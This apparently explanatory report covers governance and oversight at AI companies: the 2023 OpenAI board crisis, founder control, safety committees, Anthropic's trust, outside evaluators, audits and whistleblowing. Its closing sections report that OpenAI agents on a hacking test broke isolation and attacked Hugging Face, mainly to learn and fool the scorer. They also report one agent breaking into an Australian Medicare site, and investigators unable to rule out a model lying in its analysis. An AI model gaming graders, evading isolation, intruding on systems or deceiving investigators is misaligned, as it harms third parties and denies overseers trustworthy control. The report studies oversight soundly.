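Murati and Sutskever had supplied most of the board's evidence, yet both signed the letter, which suggests that the missing explanation was not the whole problem. But by then the revolt was under way, and they feared that OpenAI was about to fall apart. A fuller statement on Friday might have prevented the revolt, though it might also have exposed Murati as a source.

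Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI had been about to let staff sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, about three times its value earlier that year, and the sale could have made some of them millionaires. After the dismissal, some investors considered valuing their stakes at zero.

Nearly everyone signed, so it is hard to tell how many did so for that reason. According to an account on Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury in 2026 that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Her account makes sense, although she had left OpenAI by then and was critical of it, which gave her a reason to play down her support for Altman.

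The letter also put pressure on people who hadn't yet signed it. An employee might think the board was right but want to stay only if at least half of her colleagues do. On Friday she expects most of them to stay, so she does nothing. Once 500 of the 770 have threatened to leave, the company may soon not exist, and bringing Altman back looks like the only way to save it, so she signs too. We therefore can't assume that all 745 people signed because they had confidence in Altman, or that all of them signed to protect their shares.

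OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft probably mattered as much as the shares did. Months earlier, Altman had told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI's work. Microsoft doesn't appear to have threatened to cut off the servers, but it did more damage by offering jobs. Skilled researchers could have found work elsewhere individually, but Microsoft offered them a place to carry on together under the same leader.

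That offer also weakened the board's last resort of letting OpenAI collapse rather than taking Altman back. Toner told the Wall Street Journal soon afterward that the nonprofit's mission "comes first". But if OpenAI had collapsed, Altman and most of the staff would have continued the same work at Microsoft, whose directors had no such mission.

Finally, the removal may have failed because it was unjustified. WilmerHale later concluded that the board was entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct hadn't required it. The revolt is poor evidence either way. Most employees knew almost nothing about the board's reasons, so they were about as likely to rebel against a justified dismissal as an unjustified one.

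The other three explanations complement one another. Employees' shares and Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave credible, and the board's silence gave employees no reason to hold back. In a weekend, the directors couldn't have changed who supplied OpenAI's computers or how it paid its staff. They could have prepared an explanation, but they would still have had to convince people who stood to lose a lot of money by agreeing with them.

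### The argument that profit wins anyway

Some scholars think a board like OpenAI's would struggle no matter how well it prepared. They draw on *amoral drift*, a company's gradual loss of its social aims under market pressure, which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described in 2017.

Their example is a takeover. Suppose shares in a careful AI company trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to cut its safety testing offers $110. A shareholder who owns a few hundred of its ten million shares might prefer the company to stay careful. But her decision will hardly affect whether the bid succeeds, so she takes the extra $10, and the other shareholders do the same. Managers who foresee this may cut the testing themselves to raise profits and keep bidders away.

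OpenAI had protected itself against ordinary shareholders, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the threat came from employees, who had been given shares, and Microsoft, which had a stake in the profits. Unlike ordinary shareholders, these "superstakeholders" could withhold the labor and computing power that OpenAI needed to survive. A start-up can hardly avoid creating superstakeholders, because it rarely has enough cash to pay for scarce skills without offering shares or a stake in its profits. One alternative is a loan that the company doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals, but few investors would want to make one.

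Within weeks of the dismissal, Tallarita (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*. Matteo Gatti summarizes the reasoning in his Jotwell review. By hiring Altman and his team, Microsoft could in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Any company that places strict limits on itself faces this risk if its people can take their knowledge to a company without such limits. Even if lawyers could write a perfect ban on putting profit first, investors would prefer companies without one.

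Tallarita still wants AI companies to experiment, for example by appointing directors with more varied views and expecting them to spend more time on the job. But he thinks governments will have to take over, because a board may be unable to switch off an AI that has become uncontrollable (Board Agenda, 2023).

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes its explanation of what happened in November 2023 as speculation. The theory fits the outcome, but so does Campbell's account, in which people signed the same letter for different reasons, including concern about safety and concern about their shares.

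### The argument that the directors did too much

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, accept that directors with a social mission may give in to profit. They think people have overlooked the opposite danger, that directors whom investors can't remove, and whose success nobody can measure, may harm both the investors and their own mission.

Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it let independent directors overrule it on matters of social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they wouldn't renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the fight that followed, and the next year it gave that company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently.

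Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly destroyed the company, Altman came back, and all but one of those who had fired him left the board. Several of the researchers who cared most about safety later left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI.

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they have only two cases. It is also hard to know how much of the later damage the dismissal caused, since some of those researchers might have left anyway. If the directors had done nothing, Altman would have kept his board seat and nobody would have investigated him. But Toner and McCauley would still have been directors and could have kept asking for documents, which is how Toner says she discovered the problem with the GPT-4 approvals.

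Fried and Reiter think that letting a large majority of investors remove such directors reduces the investors' risk, but also reduces the directors' power to protect the public. They say they don't know whether society is better off with directors at OpenAI whom investors can't remove. Giving investors that power might not have changed much in 2023, because investors and staff forced most of the directors out without any formal power to do so. Stronger legal protection wouldn't have helped the directors either, since nobody disputed their right to dismiss Altman. They needed a supplier and a staff who would keep working after he left. A board that wants to be able to dismiss its chief executive could prepare by arranging computing contracts that survive a change of leader and gathering evidence it can show employees on the day of the dismissal.

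## Who can overrule the chief executive at each AI company

OpenAI's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and a trust at Anthropic can replace most of the company's directors. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive has enough votes to replace directors who oppose him. OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed work in 2026, but published accounts don't show a board or trust forcing either chief executive to do something he opposed. Outsiders therefore can't be sure how the two companies' safeguards would work in a serious dispute.

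| | Who chooses and removes directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can stop a release | What they may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | The foundation's board | The corporation's board, whose members the foundation can replace | Management, or the foundation's safety committee | The committee's chair gets the safety information that goes to the corporation's board |
| **Anthropic** | The trust chooses four of seven. Stockholders choose the rest, and the founders have most of the votes. | A majority of the board | Management, or the board | Directors can inspect company records. The trust gets notice of certain board actions. |
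| **Meta** | Mark Zuckerberg, through his votes | The board, but he could replace it | Management, or the board | Directors can inspect company records |
| **Google DeepMind** | Larry Page and Sergey Brin have most of the votes for Alphabet's board | Sundar Pichai can replace the laboratory's head. Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai. | Google's management, or Alphabet's board | Alphabet's directors can inspect company records |
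| **xAI** | Elon Musk, through his votes in SpaceX | Musk can replace the division's president. SpaceX's board can dismiss Musk, but he could replace it. | SpaceX's management, or its board | SpaceX's directors can inspect company records |

### OpenAI's foundation and corporation

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit that had controlled the business became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation holds special shares that let it appoint all the corporation's directors and replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

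The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change because they supervise charities. They agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI made a series of promises. The most important terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) are these:

1. The corporation needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create other shares that vote for directors.
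2. When the corporation's directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
3. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an approval right over the corporation's safety decisions. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
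4. The committee's chair may not be a director of the corporation, but can attend all its board and committee meetings.
5. The foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors.

These commitments are much more credible than a pledge on a website because they are fairly specific, a San Francisco court can settle disputes over them, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without California's consent. But if the foundation's directors decided to give up control, the attorney general would get three weeks' notice to review the plan and would need some other legal power to stop it.

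California's attorney general also depended on OpenAI's candor, agreeing not to object while "solely relying" on information that the company had supplied and said was accurate.

### What the safety committee can see

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He receives everything that the corporation's board regularly gets, plus anything else it gets about safety. If managers never tell that board about a dangerous incident, this clause doesn't entitle Kolter to hear about it either. He isn't one of the corporation's directors, and that independence may limit his access because he lacks their ordinary legal right to inspect its records.

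The foundation can also get information from the corporation, which must provide the research, models and employees that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. The committee could use this right to have its own experts test a model. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous models, also lets the committee demand reports from management. The framework leaves release decisions to the chief executive or someone he designates, but the board can reverse them.

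The committee can use these rights only if it knows what to ask for and has people to study the answers. Its members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, found no public evidence in September that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the corporation "ensures safety" and that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization". But he was answering a question about staff for safety research, so he may not have meant to dismiss the committee's role.

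The attack on Hugging Face shows why access matters. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, four days before the attack began. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these events. If nobody had, the committee could not have used its power to intervene when OpenAI most needed it to. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

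It is also unclear whether the committee could have stopped the evaluation. California's agreement explicitly lets the committee halt a release, but OpenAI hadn't released the model. The committee oversees safety in "model development", which suggests that its authority covers internal tests. However, OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines the committee's approval right.

### How independent OpenAI's directors are

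In September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who didn't also sit on the corporation's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists OpenAI's promise to have at least two such directors within a year, including the committee's chair. With about a month left, OpenAI hadn't named the second. In July it had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant enough customer for OpenAI to profile on its website.

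The foundation is supposed to step in if the corporation's directors neglect the mission. While the boards overlap this much, nearly all the foundation's directors would be judging their own decisions. When OpenAI gave the committee its current form in 2024, Kolter's colleagues on it were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, who all now sit on both boards. If the membership hasn't changed, halting a release would require at least two of those three to overrule a company they also direct.

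Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit's directors tried to in 2023 by dismissing Altman, but their failure supports his broader point. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, was more hopeful and told Route Fifty that the agreement envisioned a "pretty active role" for the safety committee (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

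Jesse Fried, who wrote with Reiter about the Ben & Jerry's dispute, has the opposite worry from Weissman. He told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's directors are no more constrained than they were in 2023. He doesn't expect the current ones to do "anything crazy", but thinks that a structure has to work for decades, including under less congenial successors. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman, and Taylor joined as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, so Fortune's statement that Altman chose the current board is too simple.

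Weissman and Fried could both be right. Directors can be legally free to overrule a chief executive and still be unwilling to do it.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its trust in 2023. It has five trustees, and the current chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Under the original terms, trustees serve for one year and elect their successors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company.

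The trust's power comes from a special class of shares. At first these let it elect one of five directors, and that number was due to rise to three as time passed and Anthropic raised more money (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). When Anthropic listed its shares, The Tech Portal reported that the trust now elects four of seven directors.

The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If the trustees became convinced he had misled the board, they could urge their four directors to dismiss him, and four votes out of seven would normally be enough. If two of the four refused, the trustees could replace them and try again, but this would take time, and they would have to find capable people willing to confront the founders.

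The trustees have even less influence over a particular model. They don't set the company's strategy. Under the 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated safety official decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and had to tell the board and the trust before going ahead. The trust also gets advance notice of certain major board actions. thezvi thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

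The board has its own safety and risk committee, of the kind the White House Accord calls for. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

### How stockholders can change the trust

The original design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an untested idea and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company hadn't published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

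thezvi concludes from the company's share-offering documents that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. Employees have special shares that let them vote on a few matters, almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. That may make them care less about their own wealth than OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but they could be just as loyal to their chief executive.

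The trust therefore protects Anthropic's mission better against outside investors than against the company's founders. It could probably act against Amodei if he lost the confidence of the other founders or the staff, but if both groups still supported him, they might be able to change the trust's powers.

The founders also control most other stockholder votes. The cover of Anthropic's registration statement describes a single "Class F" share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. The share keeps 50.1% of those votes even if Anthropic issues more stock. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that public investors can't outvote it.

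This share belongs to a company whose members are the seven co-founders. Each has one vote, so Amodei normally needs at least three of the others to direct the share's votes. One of them is his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. If no majority agrees, the share's votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

The founders' power can end if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. A 450-day period then begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. The trust would keep its right to appoint directors. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, making it harder for investors to replace the directors quickly.

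### Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg alone holds the voting power at Meta that seven people share at Anthropic. In 2025 he held about 61% of the votes with about 13% of the shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one. At ten votes per share, a shareholder needs slightly more than one-eleventh of the shares to outvote everyone else.

Meta's directors have the legal power to dismiss Zuckerberg, who is also their chairman. But he could vote them out and elect replacements who would reinstate him. They can still advise him, refuse to approve a transaction, or resign publicly, which might embarrass him into changing course.

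At Alphabet, Google's parent company, co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half the votes. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, answers to a board he can't appoint by himself. This is closer to Fama and Jensen's separation of making decisions from approving them, though other shareholders can't outvote the two founders together.

Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders to elect a board of its own. Its founders spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021. Demis Hassabis's new title of chairman therefore does not mean he leads a board that could overrule Pichai. Google's policy on dangerous models assigns reviews to internal safety councils, whose members may be experts but work for Google.

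Musk reportedly held about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of its votes before the merger with xAI. The public offering in June 2026 can't have reduced his power much. SpaceX raised $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, according to The Tech Portal, so it sold only around 4% of the company. A SpaceX director who is worried about an AI model would therefore have to persuade Musk.

xAI once had a legal duty to consider the public. It began as a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic did, but had given up that status by May 2024 without announcing it, as CNBC reported more than a year later. A company's public purpose may not last if the people who control its votes can remove it.

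### The arguments for and against founder control

A founder with most of the votes can act quickly and accept a loss that other investors would reject. In the earlier takeover example, a founder with 50.1% of the votes could refuse to sell to the bidder who planned to cut safety testing. She could also delay a model for six weeks without fearing that investors would replace her.

Anthropic argues for its co-founders' control in its prospectus, calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the company also says there that this control could make it harder to force an unwanted merger or remove directors. That is an advantage if investors are the main threat to safety.

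However, the same votes protect a founder who wants to cut the tests herself. She may also change her mind about the mission, or come to think that winning the AI race is the best way to serve it. Investors who trusted her when they bought shares can then do little except sell them.

A founder can also control a company while bearing only a small part of the losses from her mistakes. If she owns 10% of the shares but holds most of the votes, a decision that costs shareholders $10 billion costs her $1 billion. Anthropic's Class F share separates control from ownership further, since it carries no right to profits and keeps its voting power even if the founders sell most of their other stock. The prospectus warns that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders.

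Founder control is especially dangerous when the founder's honesty is in question. Directors who owe her their seats have less reason to ask for documents, and she has less to fear if they catch her misleading them. Investors can make her consider the consequences of dishonesty, but only if they can threaten her position. So a founder who wants to protect a safety mission should give an independent body power over safety that neither she nor her investors can take away. Anthropic has gone further toward this than Meta or SpaceX, but its founders can overrule the trust with employees' help, which is a serious weakness.

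### Who made the cautious decisions of 2026

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its leading model, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. CNBC's account, as relayed by Israel National News in *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, attributes the decision to OpenAI without mentioning the board or the safety committee.

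The committee may have asked for the model to be shelved, approved a decision that managers had already made, or heard about it afterward. The same uncertainty applies to the training pauses OpenAI announced in August and September. At Anthropic, Amodei announced the six-week training delay and the 14-day wait before using new models internally, but public accounts don't show whether the board or the trust took part in either decision.

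A cautious decision by management doesn't show that a board could have forced it. If Altman wanted to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, it would have been shelved with or without a powerful committee. The committee's power matters when he wants to release a model and the committee members don't.

Managers who expect the committee to reject a model may withdraw the model first, so the lack of a public veto doesn't prove that the committee is weak either.

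Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May is the best evidence so far. He said the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said there had been no pushback. This shows that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives, but it doesn't show what would happen if management resisted.

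Suppose managers would accept a modest delay 90% of the time from a committee they had to obey, and 70% of the time from one they could ignore. If they accepted two such requests, the probability that the committee has real power would rise from 50% to only 62%. It would be much more convincing if the committee once blocked a valuable release over Altman's objection and he complied.

### What a public listing changes

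A company can sell shares to the public without giving the new owners much control. Anthropic planned to issue the founders' special share immediately before its November offering, so it would gain millions of potential shareholders and a controlling bloc at about the same time. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the arrangement with those at the two founders' listed companies.

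Nasdaq relaxes some of its rules for a company that one holder controls. The Standard reported that Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the committee that handles board nominations and governance, which has increased her influence. Without the exemption, all of the committee's members would have to be independent directors.

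Listing its shares makes Anthropic's public purpose easier to enforce. In Delaware, shareholders suing an unlisted public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose must together hold at least 2% of its shares, which at Anthropic's offering price would have been worth about $22 billion. At a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough. Such a suit would still be hard to win, because directors have wide discretion in balancing profit against the public good.

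If OpenAI lists its shares, new investors may have no vote on its directors, since only the foundation can appoint them. The foundation would have to approve any new class of shares that carried such a vote. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive a listing. Even if they do, directors and employees would see in the daily share price what a halted release was costing them. The directors' duty to consider only the mission on safety questions would then be more important and harder to follow.

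Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX are already publicly traded, so their shareholders can sell, but they can't easily use a sale to express a view on AI alone. For example, a SpaceX shareholder who sells because they distrust Musk's handling of AI also gives up a stake in the rocket business.

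## Checks that do not depend on the executive's word

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argues that AI companies should make *verifiable claims*, meaning statements that could turn out false and that people can test against evidence. For example, "An outside laboratory tested this model for 30 days before we sold it" is verifiable in a way that "We take safety seriously" is not. The paper draws a comparison with air travel, where passengers can rely on regulators, technical standards and laws instead of trusting what an aircraft maker says about safety.

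"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommended outside audits, more sharing of information about AI accidents, and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. If OpenAI had published such measurements, outsiders would know how much computing power its superalignment team received, though they could still disagree about what the company had promised.

Brundage and colleagues accept that some important claims cannot be verified. Claims about an executive's private beliefs are an obvious example. Brundage and colleagues also think governments have to give developers reasons to act in the public interest. Even a company that reports its decisions truthfully could make dangerous ones.

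The table compares four ways for outsiders to learn what executives haven't told them.

| Check | What it sees | Who pays | Who can end it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluator** | Models, records and staff, within agreed limits | The company, or the evaluator's donors | The company | Whatever the agreement excludes |
| **Required audit** | Whatever the law entitles the auditor to see | Usually the company | Legislators | Dangers that the audit standard leaves out |
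| **Whistleblower** | What one employee saw | The employee, who risks a career | The employer, by dismissing the employee, though this may be illegal | Anything nobody inside notices or dares to report |
| **Court discovery** | Private messages and sworn testimony | Both sides in the lawsuit | A judge, or both sides by settling | Anything unwritten or irrelevant to the case |

### Embedded evaluators

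An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor with standing access to a company's models, staff and records. Most outside testing is much shallower. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define that term.

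Amodei promised embedded evaluators in his September 2026 essay, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses.

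The arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that doesn't charge for its assessments, is stronger. On 15 October, Anthropic said that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but not what Anthropic removed.

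Some evaluators have less access than others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. If SecureBio never publishes a criticism, readers won't know whether it found nothing to criticize or Anthropic refused approval. An intermediate level of access lets evaluators publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

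Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the negotiations over the terms said Anthropic had since become more open.

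OpenAI has moved more slowly, and said in autumn 2026 that it was still finalizing contracts with outside assessors. It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its sensitive-information rules. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak". If he is right, evaluators at OpenAI may learn less from interviews than their formal access suggests.

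OpenAI has let outsiders look for faults and publish them. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The two testers found new vulnerabilities.

### Audits that the law requires

A company can withdraw from a voluntary evaluation if it expects embarrassing findings, but not from an audit that the law requires. Illinois's SB 315 is an attempt to require outside audits of large AI developers. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The 2025 version of another California bill, AB 1405, would have made AI auditors enroll with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

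An audit is only as demanding as the standard it applies. If a law tells the auditor to check whether a company followed its own safety framework, a company with a weak framework can pass easily. If the law instead sets a fixed list of tests, companies may prepare for those tests and neglect dangers that legislators didn't foresee. One answer is to let the auditor also report serious problems outside the standard, but a company that picks its own auditor could then avoid inquisitive ones.

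### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a problem that no evaluator thought to ask about. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An AI developer can't punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and pass its reports to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report that accuses an officer doesn't have to be shown to that officer. The channel gives directors some information that the chief executive hasn't selected. Suppose a safety engineer knows that a model didn't get a review required by the company's published framework. She could report this anonymously, and the board should hear of it within three months, though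 the model might be on sale by then.

SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't cover contractors or most other employees, and its list of protected recipients doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators. A safety researcher who takes an internal document to METR without permission therefore can't count on the law for protection.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and others introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and protect reports of security vulnerabilities and failures to address serious dangers. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later sue. The bill would also stop employers from making workers sign these rights away, which matters because under OpenAI's old exit agreements, departing staff who criticized the company could lose their shares.

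### Court discovery

In *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit before trial, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. It is the best of the four checks for finding out what executives believed, because it can uncover messages they never expected outsiders to read. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed Sutskever's memo about Altman and his explanation of where its contents came from.

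Litigation is also slow. Sutskever gave his deposition about two years after he wrote the memo. Greg Brockman's private journal from 2017, in which he discussed whether OpenAI should remain a nonprofit, became public in January 2026. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the journal selectively. Lawyers on both sides look for what helps their case, so court exhibits include the most damaging and most flattering messages but few ordinary ones.

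Discovery also happens only if someone sues and the case gets that far. But an executive who expects to face discovery one day has a reason to be honest now.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders initially had to rely on the two companies' accounts. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. When journalists questioned Brockman on 23 July, he said OpenAI was still investigating (Fortune, 2026). In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress complained that OpenAI hadn't released the relevant logs.

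On 26 August, OpenAI published its findings, summarized in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and Redwood published theirs the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents had been taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym.

| Question | OpenAI's account | METR and Redwood's account |
|---|---|---|
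| **Why did the agents attack?** | In July, to get the test answers. In August, it added that many already had the answer and were worried about the grader. | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it |
| **What had OpenAI told them to do?** | It didn't publish the exact prompt | To use only one specified weakness, or fail the task |
| **When did staff see warning signs?** | Late May | Outside the period they examined |
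| **Did staff respond well?** | With hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response | Outside the scope of their investigation |
| **Will the new safeguards work?** | It has strengthened monitoring and isolation | Outside the scope of their investigation |

The accounts differ most on motive. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that all evidence suggested its models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers days before the attack, within hours of setting up their shared message board. OpenAI had called its findings preliminary, and by August its own account had moved most of the way toward METR's, so the difference doesn't show that its first statement was dishonest. The correction matters because agents that aim to deceive whoever is checking their work are harder to supervise than agents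 that only try to find the answers.

METR and Redwood also found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined in the attack.

Outsiders, however, still depend mostly on OpenAI to learn what its staff knew and did. A company team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't understand the significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. These admissions are fairly credible because they embarrass OpenAI, but outsiders can't tell from them whether the company left out anything worse.

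METR and Redwood couldn't fill this gap, because OpenAI set the dates they would examine and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI contributed one of these, which was whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehavior. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation. The three investigators spent six days at the company and couldn't run the main model involved. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough inquiry would need the ability to run that model, complete transcripts, staff interviews and a way to search the training data.

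The company cooperated in other ways. It first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents at work. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice, and they ended up with about 1,300. That was too many for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyze them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR said it couldn't rule out that the model had lied in its analysis.

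OpenAI could also redact any information that wasn't already public. METR reported that, apart from redactions it described in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's own report was less technical than the one Hugging Face had released in July, which included computer code and evidence from its systems. Victims are useful witnesses because they have their own records, which the company that harmed them can't redact.

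### Eighty-three days in Australia

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its agents' past behavior and discovered that one of them, while researching medical spending, had broken into an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the dates, which come largely from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November at a senator's request.

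| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| **19 June** | The agent gets into the site and retrieves non-public data. |
| **12 August** | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident. |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails a government address meant for security tips from the public. |
| **11 September** | Government staff notice the email. |
| **15 September** | They confirm the weakness and take the site offline. |
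| **19 September** | The prime minister's office learns of the incident. |
| **24 September** | The public learns of it. |

OpenAI knew for at least 29 days before it told Australia. During that time it published its account of the Hugging Face attack, and it had said in July that it would notify the owners of other affected services directly. It may have wanted to understand the incident fully before writing to anyone, or it may have hoped to avoid another scandal, and the dates fit either explanation.

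Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. "Our response here was not good enough," he said. He said OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear.

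The emails and texts are awkward for the government too. Nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the briefing of the prime minister's office. One official wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the incident without mutual agreement. An outside body can have its own reasons to keep quiet, and here the full sequence of events was published only because of a third party, the senator.

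### Auditors who need the company's goodwill

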